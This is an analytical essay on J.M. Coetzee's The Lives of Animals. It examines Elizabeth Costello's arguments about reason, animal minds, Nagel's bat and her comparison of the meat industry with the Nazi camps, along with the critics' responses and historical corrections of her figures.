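# J.M. Coetzee's The Lives of Animals: Elizabeth Costello's Lectures on Animal Minds and Moral Status

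## The Princeton lectures and the story they tell

*The Lives of Animals* (1997) is a work of fiction by the South African novelist J.M. Coetzee about an invented Australian novelist, Elizabeth Costello, who visits an American college to lecture on how people treat animals. Coetzee first read it aloud on 15 and 16 October 1997 as the Tanner Lectures at Princeton University's Center for Human Values, which each year invites a prominent figure to give two lectures and four experts to comment. He was then a professor of literature at the University of Cape Town, and he won the Nobel Prize in 2003. Since the lectures, philosophers and literary critics have argued about what Costello says and whether Coetzee means it.

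The Princeton audience had expected an ordinary lecture. In VQR's *Elizabeth Costello*, the literary critic Derek Attridge recalls the surprise in the hall when Coetzee began, without preamble, "He is waiting at the gate when her flight comes in." Coetzee kept to the story throughout, and when audience members asked questions afterwards, he tended to begin his answers with "I think what Elizabeth Costello would say is that". He had tried this method at Bennington College in November 1996, with another story about Costello, and he used it again at Berkeley and in Munich.

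The 1999 book added a foreword by Amy Gutmann, the centre's founding director, and revised versions of the four responses. The respondents were the literary critic Marjorie Garber, the philosopher Peter Singer, the historian of religion Wendy Doniger and the primatologist Barbara Smuts. In 2003 Coetzee reprinted the two lectures as chapters of a novel, *Elizabeth Costello: Eight Lessons*, without the responses or the footnotes. The footnotes had cited real scholarship in support of a fictional lecturer. In Attridge's view, this added to the doubt about what kind of text it was.

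### The visit to Appleton College

Costello's son, John Bernard, teaches physics and astronomy at Appleton College, and the story is told from his point of view. He has no opinions about animals "one way or the other". His wife, Norma, has a doctorate in philosophy and specialises in the philosophy of mind, but has found no teaching post in the town. She thinks her mother-in-law's views on animals "jejune and sentimental". On the first evening the children eat their chicken in the playroom, because Costello does not like to see meat on the table and Norma will not change their diet.

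In her lecture the next day, "The Philosophers and the Animals", Costello likens herself to the educated ape in a Franz Kafka story, compares the meat industry with the Nazi death camps, and disputes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view of how far anyone can imagine being a bat. John finds the lecture "ill gauged, ill argued". At the formal dinner, the college president supposes that her vegetarianism comes from moral conviction. She says no: "It comes out of a desire to save my soul." When he says he respects this, she points out that she is wearing leather shoes. The poet Abraham Stern stays away from the dinner in protest at the comparison with the camps and explains his absence in a letter the next morning.

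That afternoon she leads a seminar on poems about a panther and a jaguar, then debates Thomas O'Hearne, a philosophy professor at Appleton who thinks people may kill animals but should not be gratuitously cruel to them. The debate ends bitterly. In bed that night Norma calls vegetarianism a food fad and a bid for power over other people. On the drive to the airport Costello tells John that she sees only kindness in the faces around her, yet everyone seems to take part in "a crime of stupefying proportions". She wonders if she is mad. He stops the car, holds her and says, "There, there. It will soon be over."

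### Costello's case against reason

Costello knows how philosophers argue about animals. She lists some whose language she might borrow, from Aristotle to Jeremy Bentham and the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan, but says she can use it only secondhand. She also believes that arguing on those terms would concede "the entire battle".

Costello argues against a line of thought that she finds in Aquinas, Plato and Descartes. On this view, human beings can use reason to work out the rules by which the universe runs, so reason and the universe must share one nature, which is also God's. Animals obey the same rules without understanding them, so they are part of the universe but do not share its essential nature. Costello says that for Aquinas, cruelty to an animal therefore matters only because it may accustom people to being cruel to one another.

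Costello rejects the first inference. She argues that success in reasoning about the universe may reveal something about the human brain but nothing about the nature of the universe. She credits Kant with this thought but blames him for not following it through for animals. She then narrows the claim, suggesting that reason may be the essence of only "one tendency in human thought". Her example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who reached his results by intuition and had little use for proof, while G.H. Hardy at Cambridge laboriously proved those he could. She asks why, if Hardy's advantage lay in knowing the protocols of academic mathematics, those protocols should measure how close a mind is to God. She also asks how anyone knows that a captured ape was not thinking Ramanujan's thoughts, "and saying equally little". She compares reasoners to chess players who have put chess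 at the centre of the universe.

The Ramanujan example is weaker than it looks, because Hardy could check Ramanujan's results and there are no theorems by apes to check. But the last step of Costello's argument does not depend on it. She says that reason of course declares itself supreme, since it could hardly dethrone itself, and that to a being outside it, reason is "a vast tautology". For centuries, people have used this same faculty as the ground for excluding animals. At the end of the debate with O'Hearne, she concludes that if reason is the last thing she shares with a philosophical opponent, and also what sets her apart from a veal calf, she would rather talk to someone else.

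Norma answers on the night of the lecture, while she and John clear up after the children. She calls the argument shallow relativism, the kind that impresses first-year students. She says reason is not just a game, because people use it to calculate, build machines, and land a probe on Mars exactly as they predicted. John wonders whether there might be a position outside reason from which launching a probe looks much like a squirrel snatching a nut. Norma replies that there is no such position, because nobody can stand outside reason and judge it.

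Oddly, Costello agrees with Norma about that. She had told her audience that reason would already have occupied any position from which it could attack itself. *Animal Tracks in the Margin*, an article in the literary journal *ARIEL*, therefore treats Norma's words as confirming the charge of tautology. It draws that conclusion too quickly. A probe can miss Mars however confident its engineers are, so its arrival is independent evidence that their calculations were right. But the ability to reach Mars does not show that creatures without it may be killed for food. Costello can make that objection with an ordinary argument and needs no standpoint outside reason.

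Elinor Marx, of Appleton's English department, presses her on this at the seminar. Costello has argued that people use tests such as reason and speech in bad faith, to justify exploiting other creatures. Marx says that to expose false reasoning in this way is to "put a certain faith in the power of reason". She then asks about the rational horses in *Gulliver's Travels*, whose orderly vegetarian society she thinks no human could bear to live in. Costello takes up Swift and never answers the opening point, but her reply contains a good argument. The horses expel Gulliver for failing their standard of rationality, so grass-eating horses can use against a human, just as well, the standard that meat-eating humans use to set themselves above animals.

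Marx is therefore right about what Costello does, whatever she says about it. *Animal Tracks in the Margin* offers a friendlier account, taken from the philosopher Val Plumwood. Plumwood attacks a narrow rationalism that treats animals as passive objects, and she wants to recover reason from it. Her view fits Costello's remark that reason covers only part of human thinking, but not Costello's parting refusal to share reason with her opponent.

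After the lecture, a man asks Costello whether she wants to close the factory farms, end meat-eating, make slaughter more humane or stop experiments on animals. "I was hoping not to have to enunciate principles," she says. If he must have some, she tells him, "open your heart and listen to what your heart says". The philosopher Robert Pippin defends this way of thinking in *Philosophical Fiction?*. He argues that moral philosophy need not consist solely of universal rules for action, and that before deciding whether to eat animals, people have to understand what it means that their society kills animals on an industrial model and out of sight. Pippin may be right, but the man would still not know what to do about animal experiments.

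Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* did much to make the treatment of animals a subject for philosophers, agrees with Costello about meat but disagrees with her method. His reply is also a story, in which a philosopher named Peter sits at breakfast with his daughter Naomi and their dog Max, worrying about how to respond to Coetzee. When Naomi accuses him of too much reasoning and too little feeling, Peter says that he feels, but also thinks about what he feels. People who recommend feeling alone remind him of Hermann Göring, who claimed to think with his blood, and he argues that "we can't take our feelings as moral data, immune from rational criticism."

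The comparison with Göring is harsh on a woman who is asking for more sympathy, but the point stands, and Coetzee's own story contains an example. John tells Norma that he sees no difference between his mother's revulsion at meat and his own at snails. He cannot learn by consulting his heart which revulsion has a moral claim behind it.

Feeling may still move people in ways that argument cannot. Alan Northover, a literary scholar at the University of South Africa, described his own experience in a webinar that appears in the Culture & Animals Foundation's *J. M. Coetzee's "The Lives of Animals"* (2024). He said that Singer's book made him a vegetarian, but that he was moved by its descriptions of farms and laboratories and merely agreed with its philosophical argument. One reader's memory proves little, but it fits a modest version of Costello's view, that people have to picture what happens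 to animals before an argument can have any effect on them.

### Does Costello speak for Coetzee?

Singer's Peter also questions whether the arguments are Coetzee's at all, after his daughter Naomi tells him that he will easily show how weak they are. He complains that Costello can dismiss reason and principles "without Coetzee really committing himself to these claims". Norma is there to make the obvious objections, and when the lecture starts to ramble, Coetzee has her say so. Naomi suggests that her father try the same trick. Singer's own use of fiction illustrates the complaint, since a reader cannot hold him to every word that Peter says either. *Eat, Drink and Be Chary*, a review in The Nation, likewise compared Coetzee to a fox, "quick, aloof and crafty".

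Garber enjoyed the device that troubled Singer. She placed the lectures in the genre of the academic novel, along with Kingsley Amis's campus comedy *Lucky Jim*, though she found pathos in them rather than jokes. In her reading, the form separates the ideas from any author's authority. The speakers are academics, given to debating points and overstatement, and, she wrote, "We don't know whose voice to believe." She also called the form a strategy of control, because Coetzee had written a set of responses into his lectures before the real respondents spoke. Her essay closes by suggesting that, although the audience thought Coetzee was talking about animals, he may have been asking all along, "What is the value of literature?"

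*Animal Tracks in the Margin* considers this a mistake. The article borrows the term "absent referent" from the critic Carol Adams, who uses it for an animal whose fate has become a metaphor for something human. It finds animals treated this way by Garber and several other critics, among them Michael Bell, who described the animal theme as a "Trojan horse" for an inquiry into the nature of conviction. Costello herself objects to such readings, saying that when Kafka writes about an ape, she takes him to be talking "in the first place about an ape". The story supports the article here, because if the animals are a pretext, it is hard to explain why Costello weeps in the car. But Garber only asked a question, and literature is plainly one of the book's subjects, as when John asks his mother whether poetry classes will close the slaughterhouses and she says no.

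Attridge answers the charge of evasion differently. He prefers to call the arguments in the story "arguings", things that a particular person says in public at some personal sacrifice. A reader who only tests their logic misses much of their ethical force. He adds that they "have a certain weight and deserve to be taken seriously", so the fictional form does not exempt them from criticism. Robert McKay, a literary scholar at Sheffield, cautioned in the Culture & Animals Foundation webinar that readers know Costello only through John, and that some of the frailty they see in her may be a worried son's projection.

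Coetzee has declined to settle the matter. In an interview with Boyers in *The Summoning*, he said that asking what a character's authentic beliefs are "seems to me meaningless", and that his fictions do not add up to a coherent set of beliefs. He said he believes animals have intuitions of justice, but he also likened beliefs to moods, which can pass. He was plainer with Voiceless (2018), an Australian animal-protection organisation of which he is a patron. He said the book is not strictly about animal rights, although the publisher's description says it discusses them. He said it is about how human beings treat animals, and about the state of mind, "or state of soul", of a person deeply affected by that treatment. This account counts against the view that the animals are only a metaphor. It also makes Costello an object of study rather than a simple mouthpiece.

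The concern for animals is certainly Coetzee's own. Jennifer Schuessler of the *Boston Globe*, quoted in Animal People's *Veggie novelist Coetzee wins Nobel Prize* (2003), called the preoccupation "very much Coetzee's own". At that year's Nobel banquet, according to Business Standard, he had a fricassee of legumes while other guests ate guinea fowl. In a 2007 speech for Voiceless, excerpted in PETA's *Nobel Laureate J.M. Coetzee on Animal Death Camps*, he spoke for himself rather than through a character and called it "a crime against nature" to treat any living being as a unit in an industrial process.

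Coetzee has also spoken through fictional characters elsewhere. When he read at a Madrid museum for an animal-rights group, Daily Maverick's *Nobel laureate J.M. Coetzee speaks against animal cruelty* (2016) presented the words as his own denunciation: "I don't care about love. I care about justice." It also mentioned that the text was a conversation between an Australian author and her son.

In 2024 the Culture & Animals Foundation, on whose advisory board Coetzee sits, gave him its Nancy Regan Arts Prize, which honours a substantial commitment to animal rights. He gave the money to an animal-protection society in South Africa's Karoo region. In his award statement he praised the "pioneering work" of Tom Regan, who founded the organisation with his wife Nancy, for helping to shape the animal-rights movement. Costello says she can only use Regan's philosophical language at second hand, and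 feminist critics have faulted Regan for relying too much on reason. Coetzee evidently shares Costello's judgement of the meat industry, but there is much less evidence that he shares her low opinion of philosophical argument.

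## The ape and the bat: can imagination reach another animal's mind?

Costello uses imagination most persuasively before she offers any theory of it. In her first lecture she retells a series of real experiments as the chimpanzee might have lived through them. The Prussian Academy of Science kept a research station for apes on Tenerife from 1912 to 1920, and the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler tested chimpanzees there, mostly in the first half of 1914. Costello's hero is Sultan, whom she calls the best of Köhler's pupils. She would like to think that Kafka knew of Sultan when he invented his educated ape, since Köhler's book and Kafka's story both appeared in 1917, but she admits that this is speculation.

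### Sultan and the bananas

In Coetzee's version, Sultan is alone in his pen, hungry because the man who used to feed him has stopped. The man hangs bananas from a wire three metres up, drags in three wooden crates and goes away. Sultan grasps that he is supposed to think. He thinks, "Why is he starving me?" He wonders what he has done, why the man has stopped liking him, and why the man no longer wants his crates. None of these thoughts brings him food. He eats only when he asks how to use the crates to reach the bananas, and he climbs down hoping the punishment is over. The next day the man fills the crates with stones, and Sultan has to empty them first. Later the bananas lie a metre outside the pen, with a stick inside it. Thinking about the crates is now a mistake, though Costello calls it the right kind of mistake.

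She objects that an observer who counts only practical solutions in such tests cannot tell an ape who is puzzling over the man's motives from one who is thinking nothing. "At every turn Sultan is driven to think the less interesting thought," she says. She believes he is really occupied with where home is and how to get there. In the debate with O'Hearne, she applies a similar test to the researchers, saying that one who designs mazes would starve within a week in the jungles of Borneo.

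Köhler (1925), in *The Mentality of Apes*, describes a milder and more crowded scene. He would block the direct way to food, leave a roundabout way open, and see whether the ape found it. For the first box test, on 24 January 1914, he shut six young apes in a room with one box and nailed a banana to the ceiling, about two metres up. All six jumped for it. Sultan soon gave up, paced about, stopped in front of the box, tipped it towards the banana and leapt from it. He got the banana about five minutes after Köhler had put it up. Köhler mentions that Sultan had fasted for a morning before a harder test with three boxes, but implies elsewhere that he did not usually let the apes get very hungry. He also admits that he strained them too much in the first months.

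Although Costello has darkened the story, Köhler's own record supports her main complaint. When Sultan was tested alone with a basket on a string, he drummed on the wall with his feet and tried to get in touch with the other apes and with the observer, who "remains indifferent". Köhler attributed this agitation to his being alone. Nueva, a newly arrived female, gazed imploringly at Köhler, whimpered and threw herself on her back. She noticed the stick about seven minutes after first seeing the fruit. On another day Sultan seized Köhler's arm, pushed it through the bars towards some fruit, and held on until the hand was touching it. Köhler would not pull the fruit in, because that might have spoiled later experiments.

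These apes evidently took the man for someone who could help them. Köhler recorded this, often with affection, but he discussed several of the appeals together with the apes' use of people as footstools. He also knew how isolation affected them, and remarked in *The Intelligence of Apes* (1927) that a chimpanzee kept in solitude is hardly "a real chimpanzee at all". Researchers at Tenerife could have asked other questions. According to *Wolfgang Köhler's the Mentality of Apes and the Animal Psychology* (2014), the station's first director, Eugene Teuber, had begun by studying the animals' natural behaviour, particularly their body language.

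None of this shows that Sultan wondered why the man had stopped liking him, let alone that he questioned the justice of the universe, as Costello also suggests. Doniger, the historian of religion, wrote that the poetry of the passage persuaded her that Coetzee had entered Sultan's head and found better questions there than Köhler's, "if so much less falsifiable". With that last phrase she conceded a lot, as the philosopher Ian Hacking unintentionally showed in his 2000 review of the book in The New York Review of Books. He recalled that Ivan Pavlov's dogs kept falling asleep in their stalls during his experiments on conditioned reflexes, and proposed that they were feigning sleep as part of their own research into where food comes from. Hacking offered this as a fantasy, but it fits what the dogs did about as well as the thoughts Costello attributes to Sultan fit what Sultan did.

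Coetzee includes a similar puzzle in the college dinner scene. A psychologist describes a chimpanzee, raised among people, who sorted photographs and put her own picture with those of humans. She may have thought of herself as human. Costello suggests that she may have been separating free creatures from captive ones, and the president thinks she may have wanted to please her keeper. We can imagine all three explanations, but we can't tell which is right by imagination alone. We might be able to tell if she also sorted photographs of apes in the wild and people behind bars.

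### What Nagel argued about bats

Costello next turns to Thomas Nagel and calls his answer to a question about bats "tragically limited". Nagel (1974) wrote *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* to explain why nobody understood how the mind could be reduced to physics, not to discuss how people should treat animals.

Nagel defined an organism as conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, by which he meant how things are for the organism itself. He then considered how reduction works elsewhere in science. A Martian without sight could still understand lightning, because there is more to lightning than how it looks. Scientists get closer to what lightning is by leaving the human point of view behind. But when they study an experience, the point of view is what needs explaining, so leaving it behind takes them further from what the experience is. Nagel concluded that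 nobody yet had any idea how physicalism, the view that mental events are physical events, could be true, though he did not conclude that it is false.

Nagel chose bats because they are mammals, so hardly anyone doubts that they are conscious, and because most of them find their way by sonar, which is unlike any human sense. Someone who imagines having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat. He was willing to ascribe pain, fear, hunger and lust to bats in a general way, but he thought people could not conceive of the specific character these experiences have for a bat.

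Nagel is less strict in his footnotes than Costello makes him out to be. In one, he allows that it may be easier than he supposes to cross the barrier between species. Some blind people detect nearby objects from the echoes of clicks or cane taps, and a person who knew what that was like might roughly imagine a bat's much finer sonar. He adds that even between two human beings, understanding is only partial.

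In another note, Nagel distinguishes two ways of imagining. In perceptual imagination, a person enters a state like the one of perceiving the thing, as when picturing a frightened bat. In sympathetic imagination, the person enters a state like the thing itself, such as something like the bat's fear, which is possible only with mental states. Nagel therefore allows for sympathetic imagination of an animal's experience, but only to the extent that a person can enter a state resembling the animal's.

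Like Costello, other readers have made Nagel sound more absolute than he was. Hacking credits him with convincing most philosophers that there is "no sense to the question" of what it is like to be a bat, yet Nagel warned against dismissing as meaningless the claim that bats have experiences as rich as ours. Salzani (2022) recounts in *Looking at Bats* that Donald Griffin, who co-discovered echolocation in bats, accused Nagel of "paralytic perfectionism". Griffin objected that partial knowledge is still worth having, which Nagel grants in his footnote about blind people.

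### Costello's three answers

Costello first replies with the example of her own death. She says that for instants at a time she knows what it is like to be a corpse, "dead and alive at the same time", and that the knowledge fills her with terror. If people can think their way into their own death despite this contradiction, she sees no reason why they cannot do the same with the life of a bat, which involves no contradiction.

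But a corpse has no experiences for Costello to get right, so she is right that the difference between what it is like for her to be a corpse and what it is like for a corpse to be one is trivial. A bat does have experiences, and Nagel's whole question is about that difference in the bat's case.

Costello next argues that Nagel has focused on the wrong thing. Being a living bat means being "full of being", she says, and so does being fully human. A creature has this fullness when it lives as an embodied soul, with limbs that extend into space, alive to the world, and one name for the experience is joy. Whether the being is a bat's or a human's is secondary. She thinks people know this fullness from their own lives, so they already know the most important thing about being a bat, even though they lack sonar. She contrasts this with Descartes's thinking self, which reminds her of a pea rattling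 around in a shell.

This is a better argument, though it answers a different question. Nagel had already allowed that bats have general states such as fear and hunger, and he could add joy without changing his paper. He and Costello disagree about which part of a bat's experience matters, and someone deciding how to treat bats has good reason to side with her. She still needs evidence that bats feel joy. Her best evidence concerns the absence of joy. She says that zoos and laboratories, where animals cannot move freely, have devastating effects on them, a claim that keepers and scientists can check.

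Her last answer is the one she calls proof. The novel that made her famous, *The House on Eccles Street*, is about Marion Bloom, the wife of the hero in James Joyce's *Ulysses*. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Costello thought her way into the existence of Marion Bloom. If she had failed, Appleton would not have invited her.
2. Marion Bloom never existed.
3. Anyone who can think her way into a being who never existed can do the same with any being that shares "the substrate of life" with her.
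4. She can therefore think her way into a bat, a chimpanzee or an oyster.

In Singer's story, the daughter, Naomi, replies that you need not be a philosopher to see what is wrong with this argument. Characters aren't hard to imagine just because they don't exist, since a novelist can base a character on herself or on someone she knows. Bats and oysters are hard to imagine because they are so much less like us than Marion Bloom is.

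Naomi could have gone further. A novelist can get very little wrong about an invented character. Costello has to stay roughly consistent with Joyce, but beyond that, if she writes that Marion is lonely, then in her book Marion is lonely. A bat's experiences, whatever they are, do not depend on how someone imagines them. The invitation to Appleton is weak evidence because it shows that human readers found a human character convincing, and no bat can tell us whether a novel portrays bats accurately. The third premise also proves too much. An oak tree shares the substrate of life with Costello, but few people would say she could think her way into an oak. It is uncertain whether an oyster has any experience to imagine.

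Costello can give up all three arguments and still keep an important claim about sympathy. She says that sympathy depends on the person who sympathises and hardly at all on its object. Some people can imagine being someone else, some cannot, and some can but choose not to. She counts among the last group the people who lived near the Nazi camps and did not picture themselves in the cattle cars. On this reading, her claim that the sympathetic imagination has no bounds is about willingness, and means that no one may refuse in advance to consider a creature's life. Nagel's argument does not count against this, because a person can ask what a cage is like for a bat without knowing what sonar is like.

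But being willing to sympathize with a bat is not enough to know what it needs. A kind keeper who imagines that bats fear the dark, as children do, might leave the lights on all night. Sympathy has to be open to correction, and the other ways writers have proposed to understand animal minds differ mainly in how much correction they allow.

### Poems, horses, baboons and brains

At the seminar Costello hands out a poem by Rainer Maria Rilke about a caged panther and two by the English poet Ted Hughes about a jaguar. She thinks Rilke uses his panther as a stand-in for something else, a force circling a centre until the will is stupefied, while Hughes records an engagement with the animal. He knows the jaguar by the way it moves, and his readers have to inhabit that movement. She says that when we read the poem "we are for a brief while the jaguar", but she stresses that this means inhabiting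 "another body" and not another mind.

This avoids the difficulty about sonar, since humans and jaguars both have muscles and legs. But the two poets looked at caged big cats and described them in opposite ways. Rilke's panther is numb, while Hughes's jaguar is, in Costello's words, "elsewhere", and the cage has no reality for him. The poems can't settle which is true of a particular cat. Hughes's version is also hard to reconcile with what Costello said the day before about the harm of confinement, because a zoo visitor who believed it would have no reason to pity the jaguar. Costello herself says that Hughes is really writing about jaguars in general, so the poem, though vivid, has something Platonic about it.

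Doniger prefers a humbler example, a story the anthropologist A.R. Radcliffe-Brown used to tell to mock a style of reasoning. A farmer whose horse had strayed went into the paddock, chewed some grass and asked himself, "Now if I were a horse, which way would I go?" Another anthropologist, E.E. Evans-Pritchard, warned that the exercise was futile, but Doniger, who keeps a horse, thinks it quite useful. If the farmer walks to a field with better grass and finds the horse there, perhaps he has thought like a horse, even if he didn't enjoy the grass. Unlike Costello's and Hughes's methods, the farmer's can be tested, because he will know he was wrong if the horse isn't in the field.

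Her other example, an old Chinese parable, has no such check. The Taoist Zhuangzi watches minnows darting under a bridge and remarks on the pleasure of fishes. His friend Huizi asks how he can know, not being a fish. Zhuangzi asks how Huizi, not being Zhuangzi, can know that he doesn't. He finally says he knew it from his own feelings on the bridge. Doniger concludes that no one can prove that someone else does not know how animals feel. That is true, but it applies equally to someone who is mistaken about fish.

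Barbara Smuts, the primatologist who replied to Coetzee, was struck that none of his characters describes meeting an animal, although Costello apparently keeps cats. O'Hearne says in the debate that friendship with animals is impossible because people have too little in common with them. Smuts answers by drawing on her years among wild baboons in Kenya, where she knew each of the 140 baboons in the troop. At first she tried to behave like a neutral object, but the baboons insisted on treating her as a social being, so she had to learn their manners. She found that if she turned her face away but held her ground, a charging male with bared teeth would stop short. When she returned to one troop after seven years, the adults let her walk among them, but they moved away when she called over a colleague they had never met.

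Smuts says that living among baboons taught her what Costello means by joy. Adolescent females ended solemn greetings with a somersault, and the baboons spent hot middays lying on their backs in the shade with their feet in the air. Smuts is also imagining when she calls this contentment. But she acted on her interpretations, and a baboon she misread could hurt her, which would show her the mistake.

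From this Smuts develops an account of personhood as a way of relating to others as subjects with experiences of their own. A human being who treats an animal as an anonymous object gives up her own personhood, not the animal's. In a footnote Smuts applies the word "person" to any animal that can form personal relationships, even if only with its own kind, so a baboon that has never met a human still qualifies. Her method works best with social animals whose gestures a patient observer can learn. It is less useful for understanding a bat hunting in the dark, and no use for understanding an oyster.

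Nagel ended his paper by proposing an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to those who cannot have them, without relying on empathy. The philosopher Kathleen Akins took up the proposal in 1993 using neuroscience research on bats, and Salzani gives a critical account of her work. Griffin had suggested that listening takes the place of seeing in bats, and the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that bats use echoes to build the same sort of inner model of space that people build from light. Akins doubted this. She studied research on the moustached bat, whose sonar reaches only about three metres, and found that its brain needs to do very little between receiving an echo and adjusting the wings. She concluded that the bat probably does not perceive a world of objects through its sonar, and that it may have no point of view.

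Salzani accuses Akins of contempt for her subject, starting with her title, "What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?". He prefers the patient attention that Hughes and the Australian poet Les Murray give to bats in their poems. The insulting title does not make her conclusion false, but his other objections are serious. Akins generalised from one activity in one species, and left out bats' social lives and the large fruit-eating bats that do not use sonar. Automatic steering also would not show that a bat feels nothing when it is hurt. Even so, she gave a reason, as no poem could, to doubt the most natural human picture of a bat, as an animal that sees with its ears. Costello would have pointed out the harm behind some of Akins's evidence, which came from electrical probes in the brains of bats.

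Hacking thinks that moral change need not wait for such knowledge. He finds in Coetzee a sympathy between people and animals, rather than one people have for animals, and he traces it to the body. In Coetzee's memoir *Boyhood*, a boy watches a farm worker gut a sheep and recognises that his own body contains the same organs. Following David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions, Hacking argues that people must first enlarge their sympathies, and that theories of rights or utility will "fall into place much later". He expects Singer to object that people also need reasons for what they do.

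The objection is strong because people sympathize with some animals more than others. While his mother talks about jaguars during the seminar, John reflects that the animal-rights movement has to rely on gorillas, jaguars and pandas, when the animals it is really concerned about are chickens, pigs, white rats and prawns. Hacking himself says that people will have to broaden their sympathies in ways they "do not well understand".

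## The death camps: Costello's comparison and the objections to it

Costello first mentions the Nazi camps a few minutes into her opening lecture, just after promising to spare her audience the horrors of animals' lives and deaths. She returns to them at the end of that lecture, in the seminar, and in the car on the way to the airport. She presents these remarks as a single comparison, but they make at least four claims, each of which needs its own support.

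### What Costello compares

Costello begins with the people who lived around Treblinka, a camp in German-occupied Poland. They said afterwards that they had not known what was happening inside, though they might have guessed in a general way. Costello says they "could not afford to know, for their own sake". She then says that she saw no slaughterhouses, factory farms or drug-testing laboratories on her drive around Waltham that morning, but she is sure they are there.

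This parallel holds only if people in Waltham can find out what happens to animals and prefer not to. What happens must also be bad enough that they ought to know about it, but a pig need not matter as much as a person. Costello does not mention that the villagers lived under an occupier who killed people for helping Jews. A shopper in Waltham can ask about the meat without danger, so the shopper's ignorance is harder to excuse.

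Costello also says that people used to regard Germans of a certain generation with suspicion, because their hearty laughter seemed to prove how deep their sickness went. By the end of the lecture she no longer believes that guilt makes people ill. She says the bystanders probably did not wake up haggard or die of gnawing cancers, and that people "can do anything and get away with it". This view helps her case more than the earlier one, because it means that meat-eaters' good health and cheerfulness cannot show that they are doing nothing wrong.

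Costello next argues that the horror of the camps is that the killers, like everyone else, refused to imagine themselves in the victims' place. They said "It is they in those cattle-cars rattling past" and never asked how it would be to sit inside. She finds it too abstract to say that the killers treated people who shared their humanity like lice. Since she believes that sympathy has no bounds, she thinks meat-eaters similarly refuse to imagine themselves in the place of animals. Such a refusal may well explain how ordinary people let the trains go by, and how they eat meat. But it does not explain why the killing was a crime, because a guard who vividly imagined his victims' terror and carried on would have been no less guilty.

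Costello then says that an enterprise of "degradation, cruelty, and killing" surrounds her audience. She says it rivals anything the Third Reich was capable of and "indeed dwarfs it", because it endlessly brings animals into the world to kill them. This is plainly true if she means the number of deaths. If she means that it is the greater wrong, she needs a way to weigh an animal's death against a person's, and she never offers one.

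The endlessness Costello points to is also a difference between the meat industry and the death camps. The Nazis wanted a world without Jews, so the killing would have stopped had they succeeded, whereas a meat company needs a constant supply of animals. Costello calls this sort of distinction hair-splitting and says it is no consolation to slaughtered animals that people refrigerate and eat them. She is right that the victims suffer the same whatever the killers' purpose. But the Nazis' purpose, to destroy a people, was part of their crime, and the meat industry has no such purpose.

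Her fourth claim, that the Nazis learned their methods from the Chicago stockyards, is a plain matter of history.

### Numbers, soap and stockyards

Costello says that more than a million and a half people died at Treblinka, and perhaps as many as three million. Both figures are too high. The Treblinka Museum's *Number of victims* recommends 800,000 as the basis, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Treblinka* puts the toll between 870,000 and 925,000. Her upper figure matches one published in 1945 by the Soviet writer Vasily Grossman, who multiplied the capacity of the gas chambers by the time the camp had operated. Zdzisław Łukaszkiewicz, who did the first scholarly research, instead counted 156 trains of 5,000 people each, or 780,000 people. Among the later historians whom the Treblinka Museum lists, only Ryszard Czarkowski, with 1,582,000, comes near Costello's lower figure.

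The mistake doesn't weaken what Costello says about the villagers, and the slaughterhouses exceed a smaller death toll even more easily. But Coetzee's footnotes, which support many of her other statements, give no source for these numbers.

Costello asks whether the dead of Treblinka should excuse their killers because the killers needed their body fat for soap and their hair for mattresses. The camps did collect and ship victims' hair, but the soap is a legend, at least at Treblinka. The historian Raul Hilberg said in JTA's *Holocaust Scholar Denies Notion That Nazis Made Soap from Jews* that "no evidence has turned up" that soap was made from human fat. Michael Berenbaum, who headed the research institute of the Holocaust museum in Washington, says much the same in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Jewish Victims of the Holocaust*.

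Historians disagree about one place, an anatomical institute in Danzig. Two British prisoners of war and a German laboratory assistant testified that it had made soap from bodies. Hilberg doubted the evidence, pointing out that nobody knew if the photographs of bodies and the soap recipe found there belonged together. The Israeli historian Yehuda Bauer accepted the testimony in a 1990 letter, reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Soap Allegations Work Appendix*, but added that no historian had claimed the Germans produced such soap industrially. Costello told her audience that soap was made from the dead, but her argument still holds after the correction, because making soap from them would not have excused the killing even if it had happened.

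Costello brings up Chicago in the seminar, while explaining that hunters who honour their prey cannot feed four billion people. "Chicago showed us the way," she says, claiming that the Nazis learned how to process bodies from the stockyards there. Coetzee supplies no footnote for this claim either. To establish it, a historian would have to find evidence of a link, such as an official who studied the stockyards or a plan that copied them.

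The SS does not appear to have been applying a perfected industrial method in Treblinka's early months. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, by late August 1942 the gas chamber had broken down repeatedly and bodies overflowed the burial pits. The SS halted the transports and replaced the commandant, Irmfried Eberl, with Franz Stangl. Both men had worked in the programme that gassed disabled patients in the Reich, and historians usually look for the origin of the gas chambers in that programme. Stockyards and camps both relied on railways and a division of labour, but this resemblance does not show that the Nazis learned their methods from the stockyards.

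### Abraham Stern's letter

Stern, the poet who stayed away from the dinner, objects to the comparison in a letter, though he does not dispute Costello's figures. He takes her to be asking whether people who refuse to break bread with the executioners of Auschwitz can go on breaking bread with the slaughterers of animals. He accuses her of a trick with words. He grants that the Nazis treated Jews like cattle, but "it does not follow that cattle are treated like Jews." He says that this inversion insults the memory of the dead and trades on the horrors of the camps "in a cheap way".

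At first sight his logic seems wrong. If two things are alike in some respect, each is like the other in that respect. If guards packed Jews into railway cars as dealers pack cattle, then dealers pack cattle as guards packed Jews.

But "like cattle" is an accusation as well as a description. When an employee complains that her manager treats her like a child, she means that he denies her the respect due to an adult. It does not follow that a mother who sends her son to bed at eight is treating him like a humiliated employee, even if she and the manager use the same words. The complaint depends on what the employee is owed. Similarly, to say that the Nazis treated people like cattle is to accuse them of denying people what people are owed. Someone who reverses the comparison and says that cattle are treated like the Nazis' victims has to show separately that cattle are owed it too.

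Stern illustrates his objection with theology, writing that human beings are made in God's likeness but God is not made in theirs. Here the likeness runs from copy to original, as a portrait is a likeness of its sitter. Costello could reply that people have used this very idea of man as God's image to exclude animals, and that Stern is assuming what she denies. But his logical point, that a likeness need not hold in both directions, does not depend on the theological example.

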